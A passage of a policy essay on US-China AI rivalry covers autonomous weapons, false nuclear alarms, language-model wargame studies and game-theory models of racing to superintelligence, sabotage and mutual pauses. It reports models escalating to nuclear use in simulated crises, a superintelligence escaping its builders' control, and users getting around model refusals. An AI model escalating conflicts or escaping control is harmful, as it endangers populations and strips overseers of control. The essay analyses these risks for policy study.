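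Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) found some support for the military version in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study for the RAND Corporation. They ran a wargame in which human players commanded partly autonomous forces in East Asia, and the speed of those forces led to escalation the players had not intended. This was one game with imaginary technology. No real crisis is known to have escalated because two autonomous forces reacted to each other. The war in Ukraine is not a test of the idea, because both armies there are already trying to destroy each other.

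Armed forces could also interrupt the sequence by programming their systems to retreat when uncertain, or by allowing them to fire on drones but not on crewed ships. Political leaders would still have to decide whether a skirmish became a war. Qi suggests a channel between the two governments solely to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. It would be too slow to stop the first exchange of fire, but it might stop the second. The danger is greatest if software destroys something that a government cannot ignore before the two sides make contact.

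### What people did with a few minutes in 1979 and 1983

Nuclear warning systems have twice convincingly shown an attack that was not happening. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile strike. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though President Jimmy Carter was not on board. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had somehow entered the live system.

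On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He did not trust the new system and doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

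Petrov's role is easy to overstate. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from radar before launching. The 1979 case was partly a human failure, since people were responsible for keeping exercise data out of the live system. Software could also have compared the satellite and radar data, and more quickly than people could.

But the delay gave people time to consult a second source that did not share the first one's fault. It also let Petrov ask whether the attack made sense, which no one had programmed the warning system to do. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, so the officers in 1979 could spend six minutes checking and still leave the president most of that time. If the missiles had come from a submarine ten minutes away, the same check would have used more than half of the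 ten minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had even less time, and acted on what the computer reported.

Neither government is known to plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The more likely problem is that leaders have only a few minutes to question the warnings, maps and advice that AI supplies. Qi similarly writes that AI is becoming "embedded" at many places in the process, so control over the launch itself is only part of the problem.

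### When the lead threatens the rival's nuclear weapons

The dangers so far have come from errors, but another comes from AI that works very well. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700. China hides some of its missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around the country, so that enough would survive an American strike to retaliate. If American AI could find them by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals, China could lose that protection. Qi warns that the weaker side might then face a "use it or lose it" dilemma.

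To illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose a state that fires first loses 80 units because its rival still strikes back. A state that waits loses nothing if no attack comes. If one does come, it loses 82 units when most of its missiles are well hidden and 160 when the rival can find and destroy them. A state with hidden missiles should therefore fire first only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80/82, or about 98 percent. For a state with exposed missiles, the threshold is 80/160, or 50 percent. Petrov's even odds are far below the first threshold and equal to the second.

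If the United States won the race to track China's launchers, American cities would be in more danger in a crisis than before, even if the tracking systems worked perfectly. Extra testing would not help, because a more accurate system would frighten China more. A promise from Washington not to use the system would not help much either, because a satellite that finds launchers for defense also finds them for an attack.

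China can respond before a crisis. It has built hundreds of new missile silos, and Pentagon reports describe a move towards launching on warning, before incoming missiles land. Launching on warning protects the missiles, but it means Chinese officers must judge whether a warning is real, as Petrov did, with even less time if the attack comes from a nearby submarine. China may have other reasons for its build-up, including American missile defences and a wish for equal status.

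There are strong doubts about whether such tracking is possible. AI can only find patterns in what sensors collect. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and a modern submarine can be hard to hear above the noise of the sea. Trucks are easier to see, but they move. Half an hour after it was last seen, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres, though roads narrow this down. An attacker would have to follow it almost continuously, despite tunnels, decoys and bad weather.

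The United States would also have to find nearly all of China's mobile launchers at once. If China had 100 launchers and the United States had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, about five would survive on average. The chance of destroying all 100 would be only 0.6 percent, rising to 37 percent if the chance for each launcher were 99 percent. No president could count on such a strike, which suggests that a sober Chinese leader should not panic.

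Lieber and Press (2017) take the opposite view in *The New Era of Counterforce*. They argue that better sensors and computing have already made nuclear forces much easier to find and destroy, and that hiding them will get harder. Missile defences might also intercept the few weapons that survive. Some strategists welcome this, because a country that can limit the damage from a nuclear war may be better able to deter an attack on its allies.

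The danger is real even if the pessimists are wrong about the technology. The United States would keep a successful method of tracking submarines secret, and China can't test how visible its submarines are to a system it has never seen. During the missile gap, Americans armed against Soviet missiles that did not exist. China could similarly put its forces on a hair trigger against a tracking system that does not work.

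### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let copies of one model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. In *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), Cobben, Huang and colleagues gave models short written dilemmas, many based on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

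| Study | Models | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Ten runs per model in each of three scenarios | All five escalated at times; nuclear strikes were rare |
| Lamparth and colleagues | OpenAI models, including GPT-4 | Compared with 214 human experts | Broad agreement with the experts, but different choices on individual actions |
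| Payne | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 | 21 games, 329 turns | Battlefield nuclear weapons used in 95 percent of games |
| Cobben and colleagues | 15, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 | 1,535 scenarios | Models failed to choose the best action for both sides in 39 percent |

Payne's result is the most alarming. His models could choose from a long list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and none ever chose any of the eight that conceded something to the opponent. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when a game had no fixed end, but it escalated sharply and usually won when it knew that a deadline was approaching. This difference is worrying if the main effect of military AI is to create deadlines.

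But there were only 21 games, and Payne designed them as nuclear crises. He also built in accidents that could make an action more violent than the model had intended, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often real accidents would happen. The models had no information beyond the text they were given, no advisers or voters, and nothing at stake if a city was destroyed. They may have been imitating the thrillers and strategy books in their training data. People also behave more aggressively in some wargames than they would in office.

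The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues gives another reason for caution. When they told a model that its players were strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, the outcome did not change significantly. Real leaders differ from one another, and in 1979 and 1983 a good deal depended on who was on duty.

GT-HarmBench is much larger but measures something milder. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Cobben and colleagues count accelerating as a failure because both countries would be better off with limits. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. A model that recommends accelerating gives its government the standard advice, so the 39 percent failure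 rate does not measure how often models start wars.

The results for stag hunts are harder to excuse, because mutual restraint in a stag hunt is also best for the model's own side. The 15 models chose restraint in 57 percent of these cases on average, and GPT-5.2 in only 31 percent. Caution about the other side's intentions can still justify not choosing restraint. GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered the scenarios. People checked only 30 of them and agreed on the type of game in 26.

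The differences between models may matter more than the averages. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. A headquarters that replaced one model with another could therefore get very different advice without changing its policy, and its rival would have no way of knowing. Cobben and colleagues also found that changes to the game improved results by up to 31 percent, and that mediation helped most. These results don't show what a general would do with the advice, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the studies.

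### The case for autonomous weapons

Armies want autonomous weapons mainly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar estimates that software which guides a drone over the last stretch of its flight raises its chance of hitting the target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven. Ukraine and Russia also control drones through optical fibres, which nobody can jam, but a fibre a few dozen kilometres long would not reach across the Taiwan Strait.

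Autonomy can also reduce the risk to soldiers. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine and reduce the risk to pilots and aircrews, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). People piloted most of those drones remotely, so the figure is stronger evidence for uncrewed weapons than for autonomous ones.

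Losing a machine may even calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it, saying that the expected 150 deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Lin-Greenberg (2022) reports the same tendency in *Wargame of Drones*. Players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. This is good evidence that drones do not always make war more likely. But Trump said he stopped the strike about ten minutes before it was due, and software programmed to retaliate immediately would not have left him time to do so.

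The strongest military argument for autonomous weapons is that they could deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China has far more ships and missiles near the island than the United States does. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, described a plan to fill the strait with thousands of drones, an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion for about a month until help arrived. If Chinese leaders believed the plan would work, they might never order the invasion. Preventing a war between two nuclear powers would be a larger benefit than any reduction in accidents. But RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter better than drones, since an attacker who kills American sailors must expect a war.

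In defending Taiwan, though, people could still decide whether to fight and leave software to choose which ships to hit. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a landing ship at 15 knots would need nearly five hours to cross it. Commanders would have time to decide that an invasion had begun and then release drones that find ships by themselves within a fixed area for a fixed period. Jamming could not stop those drones, and China could avoid them by staying out of the area.

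A plan that depends on striking Chinese launchers and command posts before China can fire is much more dangerous. It gives an advantage to whichever side acts first, and it may threaten nuclear missiles as well as conventional ones, leaving Beijing little time to tell whether it does. The two plans can use the same drones and much of the same software. China might also try to destroy the drones in their depots at the start of a war, which would put pressure on American commanders to release them early. Storing the drones in many protected places would ease that pressure; it would cost money but would not shorten the time for human decisions.

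## Plans to reach superintelligence first, and threats to stop them

Unlike a better drone, which helps an army in one kind of fighting, superintelligence might give its owner an advantage in every kind, because it could speed up all military research at once. Some Americans therefore want the United States to build it before China can. Some strategists expect that if any country tries this, its rivals will wreck the project before it succeeds.

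### The case for getting there first

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. AGI is AI that does all intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, but many researchers think AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence, because it could take over the research that improves AI.

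Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in June 2024. He thought superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, and he feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He also thought a lead would make everyone safer. A country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to spend extra time on safety when AI was improving fastest, while a country in a close race could not do this without risking falling behind. He thought a lead would also let Washington negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, since a larger lead in the model lets the leader take more precautions.

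*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out two more arguments for it. AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so delaying it would delay any such benefits. Delay might also do little for safety, because safety researchers need advanced models both to study and to help with their research.

Donald Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and on 20 November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports. His administration now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general, so he may also have meant chatbots and drones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the United States "must stay ahead". He saw no conflict between this and an understanding with China on human control of military AI, because he considered them separate matters. In the remarks that Frudd quotes,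 neither man explains what winning would mean.

A government can also try to keep a general lead in technology without a crash programme to build superintelligence. American policy has so far looked more like this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to race.

### What has to be true

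The case for a crash programme depends on four premises:

- Superintelligence is near enough to plan for.
- The first country to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- That country can control what it has built.
- The rival will not act first, either by finishing its own system or by attacking the leader's.

Forecasts are the only evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts have since moved their estimates earlier, and some expect AGI within a decade. An earlier arrival makes racing more urgent but leaves less time to learn how to control the AI.

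It is not clear that China is trying to build superintelligence first. *Triple Risk* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public behaviour to suggest a race. On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Wu announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's roadmap does not show that the Chinese government has a crash programme, although military-civil fusion gives American officials some reason to worry about it. A secret programme would leave few public traces, but the missile gap is a warning against treating a lack of evidence as a sign that the rival is ahead.

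Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that the leader can use its advantage to secure terms that are safe for everyone. In the closest precedent, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The plan would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. A supporter of racing could reply that superintelligence would be a decisive advantage, whereas a few atomic bombs were not. *Triple Risk* argues that, in that case, Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm.

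The United States would also have to want a safety regime. After meeting Xi in November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules on AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That leaves room for some caution, but hardly any for giving up much of a lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, and they do not argue that superintelligence is far off. They identify three dangers that follow from these premises, each of which grows with the size of the advantage.

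One risk of racing to superintelligence is war. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding all the rival's missiles. Chinese leaders would then have reason to see an American project as a threat to their country's survival, and to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. American advocates have given them grounds for concern. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

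Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this danger, and think each undermines the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The American project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be very close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

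Spies create a similar problem. Soviet agents obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. If Chinese agents could steal an American model, the American lead would disappear, and if they could not, China would have a stronger reason to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would probably have improved very fast, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up. Methods that controlled last month's system might not work on this month's, and a race would leave little time to develop new ones.

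The last danger is that Aschenbrenner's project, which is meant to protect democracy from a Chinese dictatorship, could produce a dictatorship in the United States. The company, project leader or security agency that ran the system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A fast and secret project would also leave Congress and the public little chance to decide how to prevent a coup.

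### Which steps hold

If superintelligence would be militarily decisive, it follows almost directly that losing control of it would be catastrophic. The inference could fail if the advantage came from weapons that the AI designed but people operated, because an AI that went wrong would not automatically command them. But that would offer little protection if only the AI fully understood the designs.

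The premise does not establish how likely a loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that likelihood. Researchers disagree widely about it. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such a system would not necessarily escape control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk because it gives safety researchers less time with each generation of AI. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability. Even if safety research needs advanced models, a slower developer would get the same models and have longer to study them. Aschenbrenner could reply that the leader would race early and slow down later, when the time mattered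 most. That is possible, but only if the leader is far enough ahead to slow down and is willing to do so while a rival catches up.

War is the step in the argument that needs the most evidence. The premises imply that a rival would be afraid, but not that it would attack, because attacking a nuclear power could also destroy the attacker. Katzke and Futerman think China might judge that it could keep a limited strike limited. They cite a wargame on the race to advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly started direct military conflicts, but the players risked no real losses. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, although China was much weaker than it is today. *Triple Risk* adds that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would be reluctant to risk nuclear war over computers that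 seem harmless. They would be more willing if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

The danger to democracy depends on American institutions as well as on the technology. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years without becoming a dictatorship. But atomic bombs are of little use against a country's own citizens, whereas a government could use AI to watch and influence them, and to replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed partly over who decides how a powerful model may be used, and neither proposed leaving that decision to voters.

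### The lone winner's payoff

Much of the disagreement is about whether a country that races alone would be better off than if nobody raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute one set of payoffs to supporters of racing and propose a revised set. The table compares both with the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*. The numbers only illustrate each view, and their sizes are not comparable between columns.

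| Outcome for one state | Supporters of racing | Mutual race more dangerous | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Making a mutual race more dangerous, as in the middle column, does not change the type of game. The game becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is also worse than mutual restraint, as Katzke and Futerman believe. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine.

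The Manhattan Trap also gives an example in which a government would choose to race. Suppose the US government thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. Suppose it also considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. If it cares only about its own security, it will build, even though doing so risks human extinction. It would hold back only if the chance of a Chinese project fell below 10 percent. The paper's argument therefore supports verified restraint by both countries much more strongly than it supports one country stopping alone.

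### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

Without an agreement, a rival could try to make victory impossible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set out a plan for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other would destroy it in return.

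Under this plan, states watch one another's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that bids for dominance. They could start with covert operations that spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. They could also hack a data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it. They have to act before the project succeeds, because the winner might then be too strong to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect this deterrence to be stable because they think sabotage is relatively easy and rivals have a reason to attempt it whether or not the project's owner keeps control. If the owner loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. A government that foresees sabotage has little to gain from a dash for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not they have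 a policy for it.

The plan allows states to compete. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use AI in their armed forces, make chips at home and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They want to deter any one state from seeking power over all the others, which is a much narrower aim than stopping AI development.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise the threat of sabotage in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and researchers at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have also examined whether it could deter anyone. One problem is detecting a superintelligence project, because a satellite photograph does not show what a data centre's chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about detection because they expect such a project to look very different from civilian AI. That may be true of a secret government programme, but it is less likely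 if superintelligence comes from the same laboratories and data centres that produce chatbots.

It is also hard to say where the red line should be, because AI improves by degrees, whereas a nuclear missile launch is a distinct event. If China threatened to act whenever American AI made a large advance, it would be threatening ordinary commercial research. If it waited for proof of superintelligence, it might act too late. And if the two governments drew the line in different places, the United States could cross China's line without knowing.

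Hendrycks and colleagues answer these two objections partly by proposing clearly communicated steps of escalation and more openness about data centres. In a table of problems, they still class watching rival projects and defining the thresholds for action as "wicked", meaning that they have no clear solution, though they class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical task.

Dispersed computing would make sabotage less effective. A developer could spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its model elsewhere, so that an attack would set it back weeks rather than end the project. *Triple Risk* warns that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan calls for governments to track advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists, but tracking would also help a state find a rival's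 computing. Each additional site also gives spies another way in, so a developer that disperses its computing to survive an attack makes its model easier to steal.

An attack on a data centre could also escalate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a government whose data centre has just exploded may not believe that the attack is over. Even a covert cyberattack could look like the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, which would reduce deaths from a strike but might also make a strike more tempting.

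Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended deterrence, arguing that the alternatives depend on trust and that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". This is a fair point against relying on promises alone, but it does not show that sabotage would work. The leader will ignore a weak threat, while a strong one would stop anyone from winning the race and so remove the reason to enter it. The most dangerous situation may be a threat of intermediate strength, where the leader thinks it can finish in time and the laggard thinks it has one last chance to prevent that.

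### Whether a leader could promise not to use its power

The leading country could instead try to persuade its rivals that they do not need to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if superintelligence made that easy. The United States could make this promise out of self-interest, because it would gain if the promise prevented a war. In 1961, McNamara similarly saw an American interest in not threatening all Soviet missiles.

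The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, victory would change the balance of power so much that penalties that matter today might not matter afterwards. Second, governments change their minds, or voters replace them. A Chinese leader who trusted the current president would still have to worry about the next one, and about how overwhelming power might change either president.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show what kind of promise could work. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by crushing its rival. If breaking its promise reduces that gain by 20 through lost reputation, it still gains 80 and breaks the promise. The penalty has to be at least 100. Paying a large sum in advance as proof of good faith does not help. A government that has already spent 20 ends up with 80 if it attacks and −20 if it does not, so attacking still makes it 100 better off. An aggressive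 government would gladly pay such a sum if that kept its rival from attacking first.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | A broken promise damages the country's reputation | A dominant country might not care |
| Rules built into AI models | Models refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can get around refusals, and rivals cannot rule out secret models |
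| Oversight by Congress | The president must consult Congress before a first strike | A short strike without soldiers might escape the law |
| Escrow | The United States keeps valuable assets abroad and forfeits them if it attacks | The sum would have to be enormous, and the United States might take it back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons work only in response to an attack | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would lack the restriction |
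| Automatic degradation | An American first strike shuts down important American systems | A false alarm or forged signal could trigger the shutdown |

The measures at the top of the table are more practical but weaker. American law, for example, already requires the president to report the use of force to Congress within 48 hours and to end most unapproved hostilities within 60 days. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI might involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon, so it could end before either legal deadline and fall outside the bill's definition.

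Even if built-in rules made every known American model refuse to plan an attack on China, the models could still help invent a new material or sensor that engineers could use in a weapon. A model might also help build a successor without those rules. To prevent both, developers would have to restrict a great deal of useful science.

Escrow could in principle create a large enough penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country could destroy the chips. This avoids the problem of when to return a deposit, because the chips can stay abroad indefinitely while American companies keep using them. But no American government is likely to accept this soon, and Patell and Guest do not claim that it should.

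An active shield is a weapon with a built-in limit on its use. If the rule is that it may fire only after an enemy attack, it must be able to detect one, and both sides would have reasons to feed it false signals. A rule that it may not work inside Chinese territory is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its location. China would still need to check that the rule was there, that nobody could remove it, and that the United States had no large arsenal of weapons without it.

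Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, but they are more optimistic about combining several, because a rival would probably doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. To illustrate with invented numbers, if China put each of these chances at 50 percent, it would put its risk from waiting at 12.5 percent. An attack with an even chance of stopping the project would cut this risk by about 6 percentage points. If China considered nuclear war as bad as defeat, it should then attack only if the added risk of nuclear war was below about 6 percent. If a US promise not to destroy China lowered the last chance from 50 to 20 percent, this limit would fall to 2.5 percent.

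If China were already certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same promise would lower the limit only from 25 to 10 percent. The promise therefore works best while China is still unsure. The promise also does not have to last forever if China expects to catch up.

Some attempts at reassurance could backfire. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret AI weapons, Chinese analysts might conclude that such weapons were close. But public statements by the United States are the larger obstacle at present. A president who says that whoever wins this race "wins" gives China reason to doubt any American promise of restraint.

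### If winning is not decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether victory would be decisive. Supporters of racing tend to imagine a threshold that gives whoever crosses it first power over everyone else, but progress may be more gradual. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a very long lead to dominate its rival.

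Such a lead may be hard to get. Copying an advance is often easier than making it, and a laggard can use distillation or steal the leader's model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security in 2025 at 2 or 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 can stop the best-equipped foreign spies, and thought the companies could not reach 4 or 5 within a few months. A laggard that could not keep up might also resort to sabotage.

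Even a long lead in software might take years to change the military balance, because a country would still have to build factories and produce drones, missiles and ships in large numbers. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the measures that protect nuclear forces. If a few of a rival's missiles survive an attack, it can still destroy cities.

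A serious counter-argument is that AI could improve its own algorithms and turn a small lead into a large one before a rival could copy or steal the improvements. Whether this happens depends on how quickly further improvements get harder, which nobody knows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a decisive lead is possible, so they do not show that racing could never be worthwhile.

If they are right, the case for racing loses most of its urgency. A country that came second would be at a disadvantage but could recover, so cutting safety to avoid coming second would make little sense. Governments would still compete for better AI, as they compete for better aircraft, but the competition would have no final winner.

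The case against racing would also be weaker if winning did not bring total dominance. China would have less reason to attack American data centres, and whoever controlled the best American AI would have less power over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman could no longer argue that an AI out of control could defeat every army, although a much weaker system could still do great harm. Sabotage would be harder to justify because it would not be stopping a bid for total dominance. On balance, a smaller prize favours restraint, because it reduces the reward for racing more surely than it reduces the damage from an accident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a smaller prize also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

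Patell and Guest point out, however, that fear of a decisive advantage could lead to war even if no such advantage is possible. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, Trump's slogan is false, but Chinese leaders might still believe it and attack.

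## A mutual pause: when it pays and how long it can last

In a mutual pause, the United States and China would both stop training more capable AI for an agreed time and use it to learn how to control such systems. Each would give up the chance to pull ahead in return for the other doing the same. A self-interested government might accept this if its fear of disaster were strong enough relative to its fear of defeat, and if it could detect cheating in time to respond.

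### The formal case against pausing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a compact version of the argument that restraint is irrational. They measure a state's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ is a positive number that reflects the rivalry between the two. Precautions slow development, so a state that pauses for safety while its rival races always becomes less secure. Both states therefore cut safety to the lowest level they can live with. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma.

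Suppose each state would reach a capability of 100 by racing and 90 by pausing. The table gives one state's security for two values of ψ.

| Outcome for one state | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival pauses | 55 | −80 |
| Both pause | 45 | −90 |
| Both race | 50 | −100 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 40 | −110 |

Racing is the better choice in both columns, whatever the rival does. But both states do better with a mutual pause than a mutual race only if ψ is above 1. At ψ = 2, each gains 10 points from a mutual pause because it cares more about its rival's lost progress than about its own. At ψ = 0.5, each loses 5 points from the pause, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Both states gain more from pausing together as the rivalry grows more bitter, but a state that pauses alone while its rival races loses 10 points at either value of ψ.

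The formula has no term for a catastrophe. Catalini and colleagues reason that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control lies in the future. Officials may well think this way, but a calculation that leaves out the danger can't show that racing is worth it. The argument also applies most strongly to a country that stops alone, as does the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

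### When fear of disaster outweighs fear of defeat

Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues add the missing term in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. The outcome depends on four quantities:

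- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe defeat is as good as a victory, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins.

In this model, a state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while winning after a pause carries no such risk. Someone always wins, even if both states pause. A "pause" therefore means building superintelligence slowly and with every precaution, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up.

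The 15 percent figure has a loose basis in surveys. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. But they were judging the risk from advanced AI in general, not the difference in risk between racing and pausing.

If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

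where L is its chance of losing if both pause. Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. Since 15 percent of those victories go wrong, it has a 69.5 percent chance of a safe victory and a 12.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.695 − 0.123C, which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds 1.59.

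Pausing achieves less if the rival races, because a catastrophe may happen anyway. A state then pauses only if C is above 8.86. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives both thresholds for equal states.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Both race | Each pauses only if it trusts the other | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
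| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |

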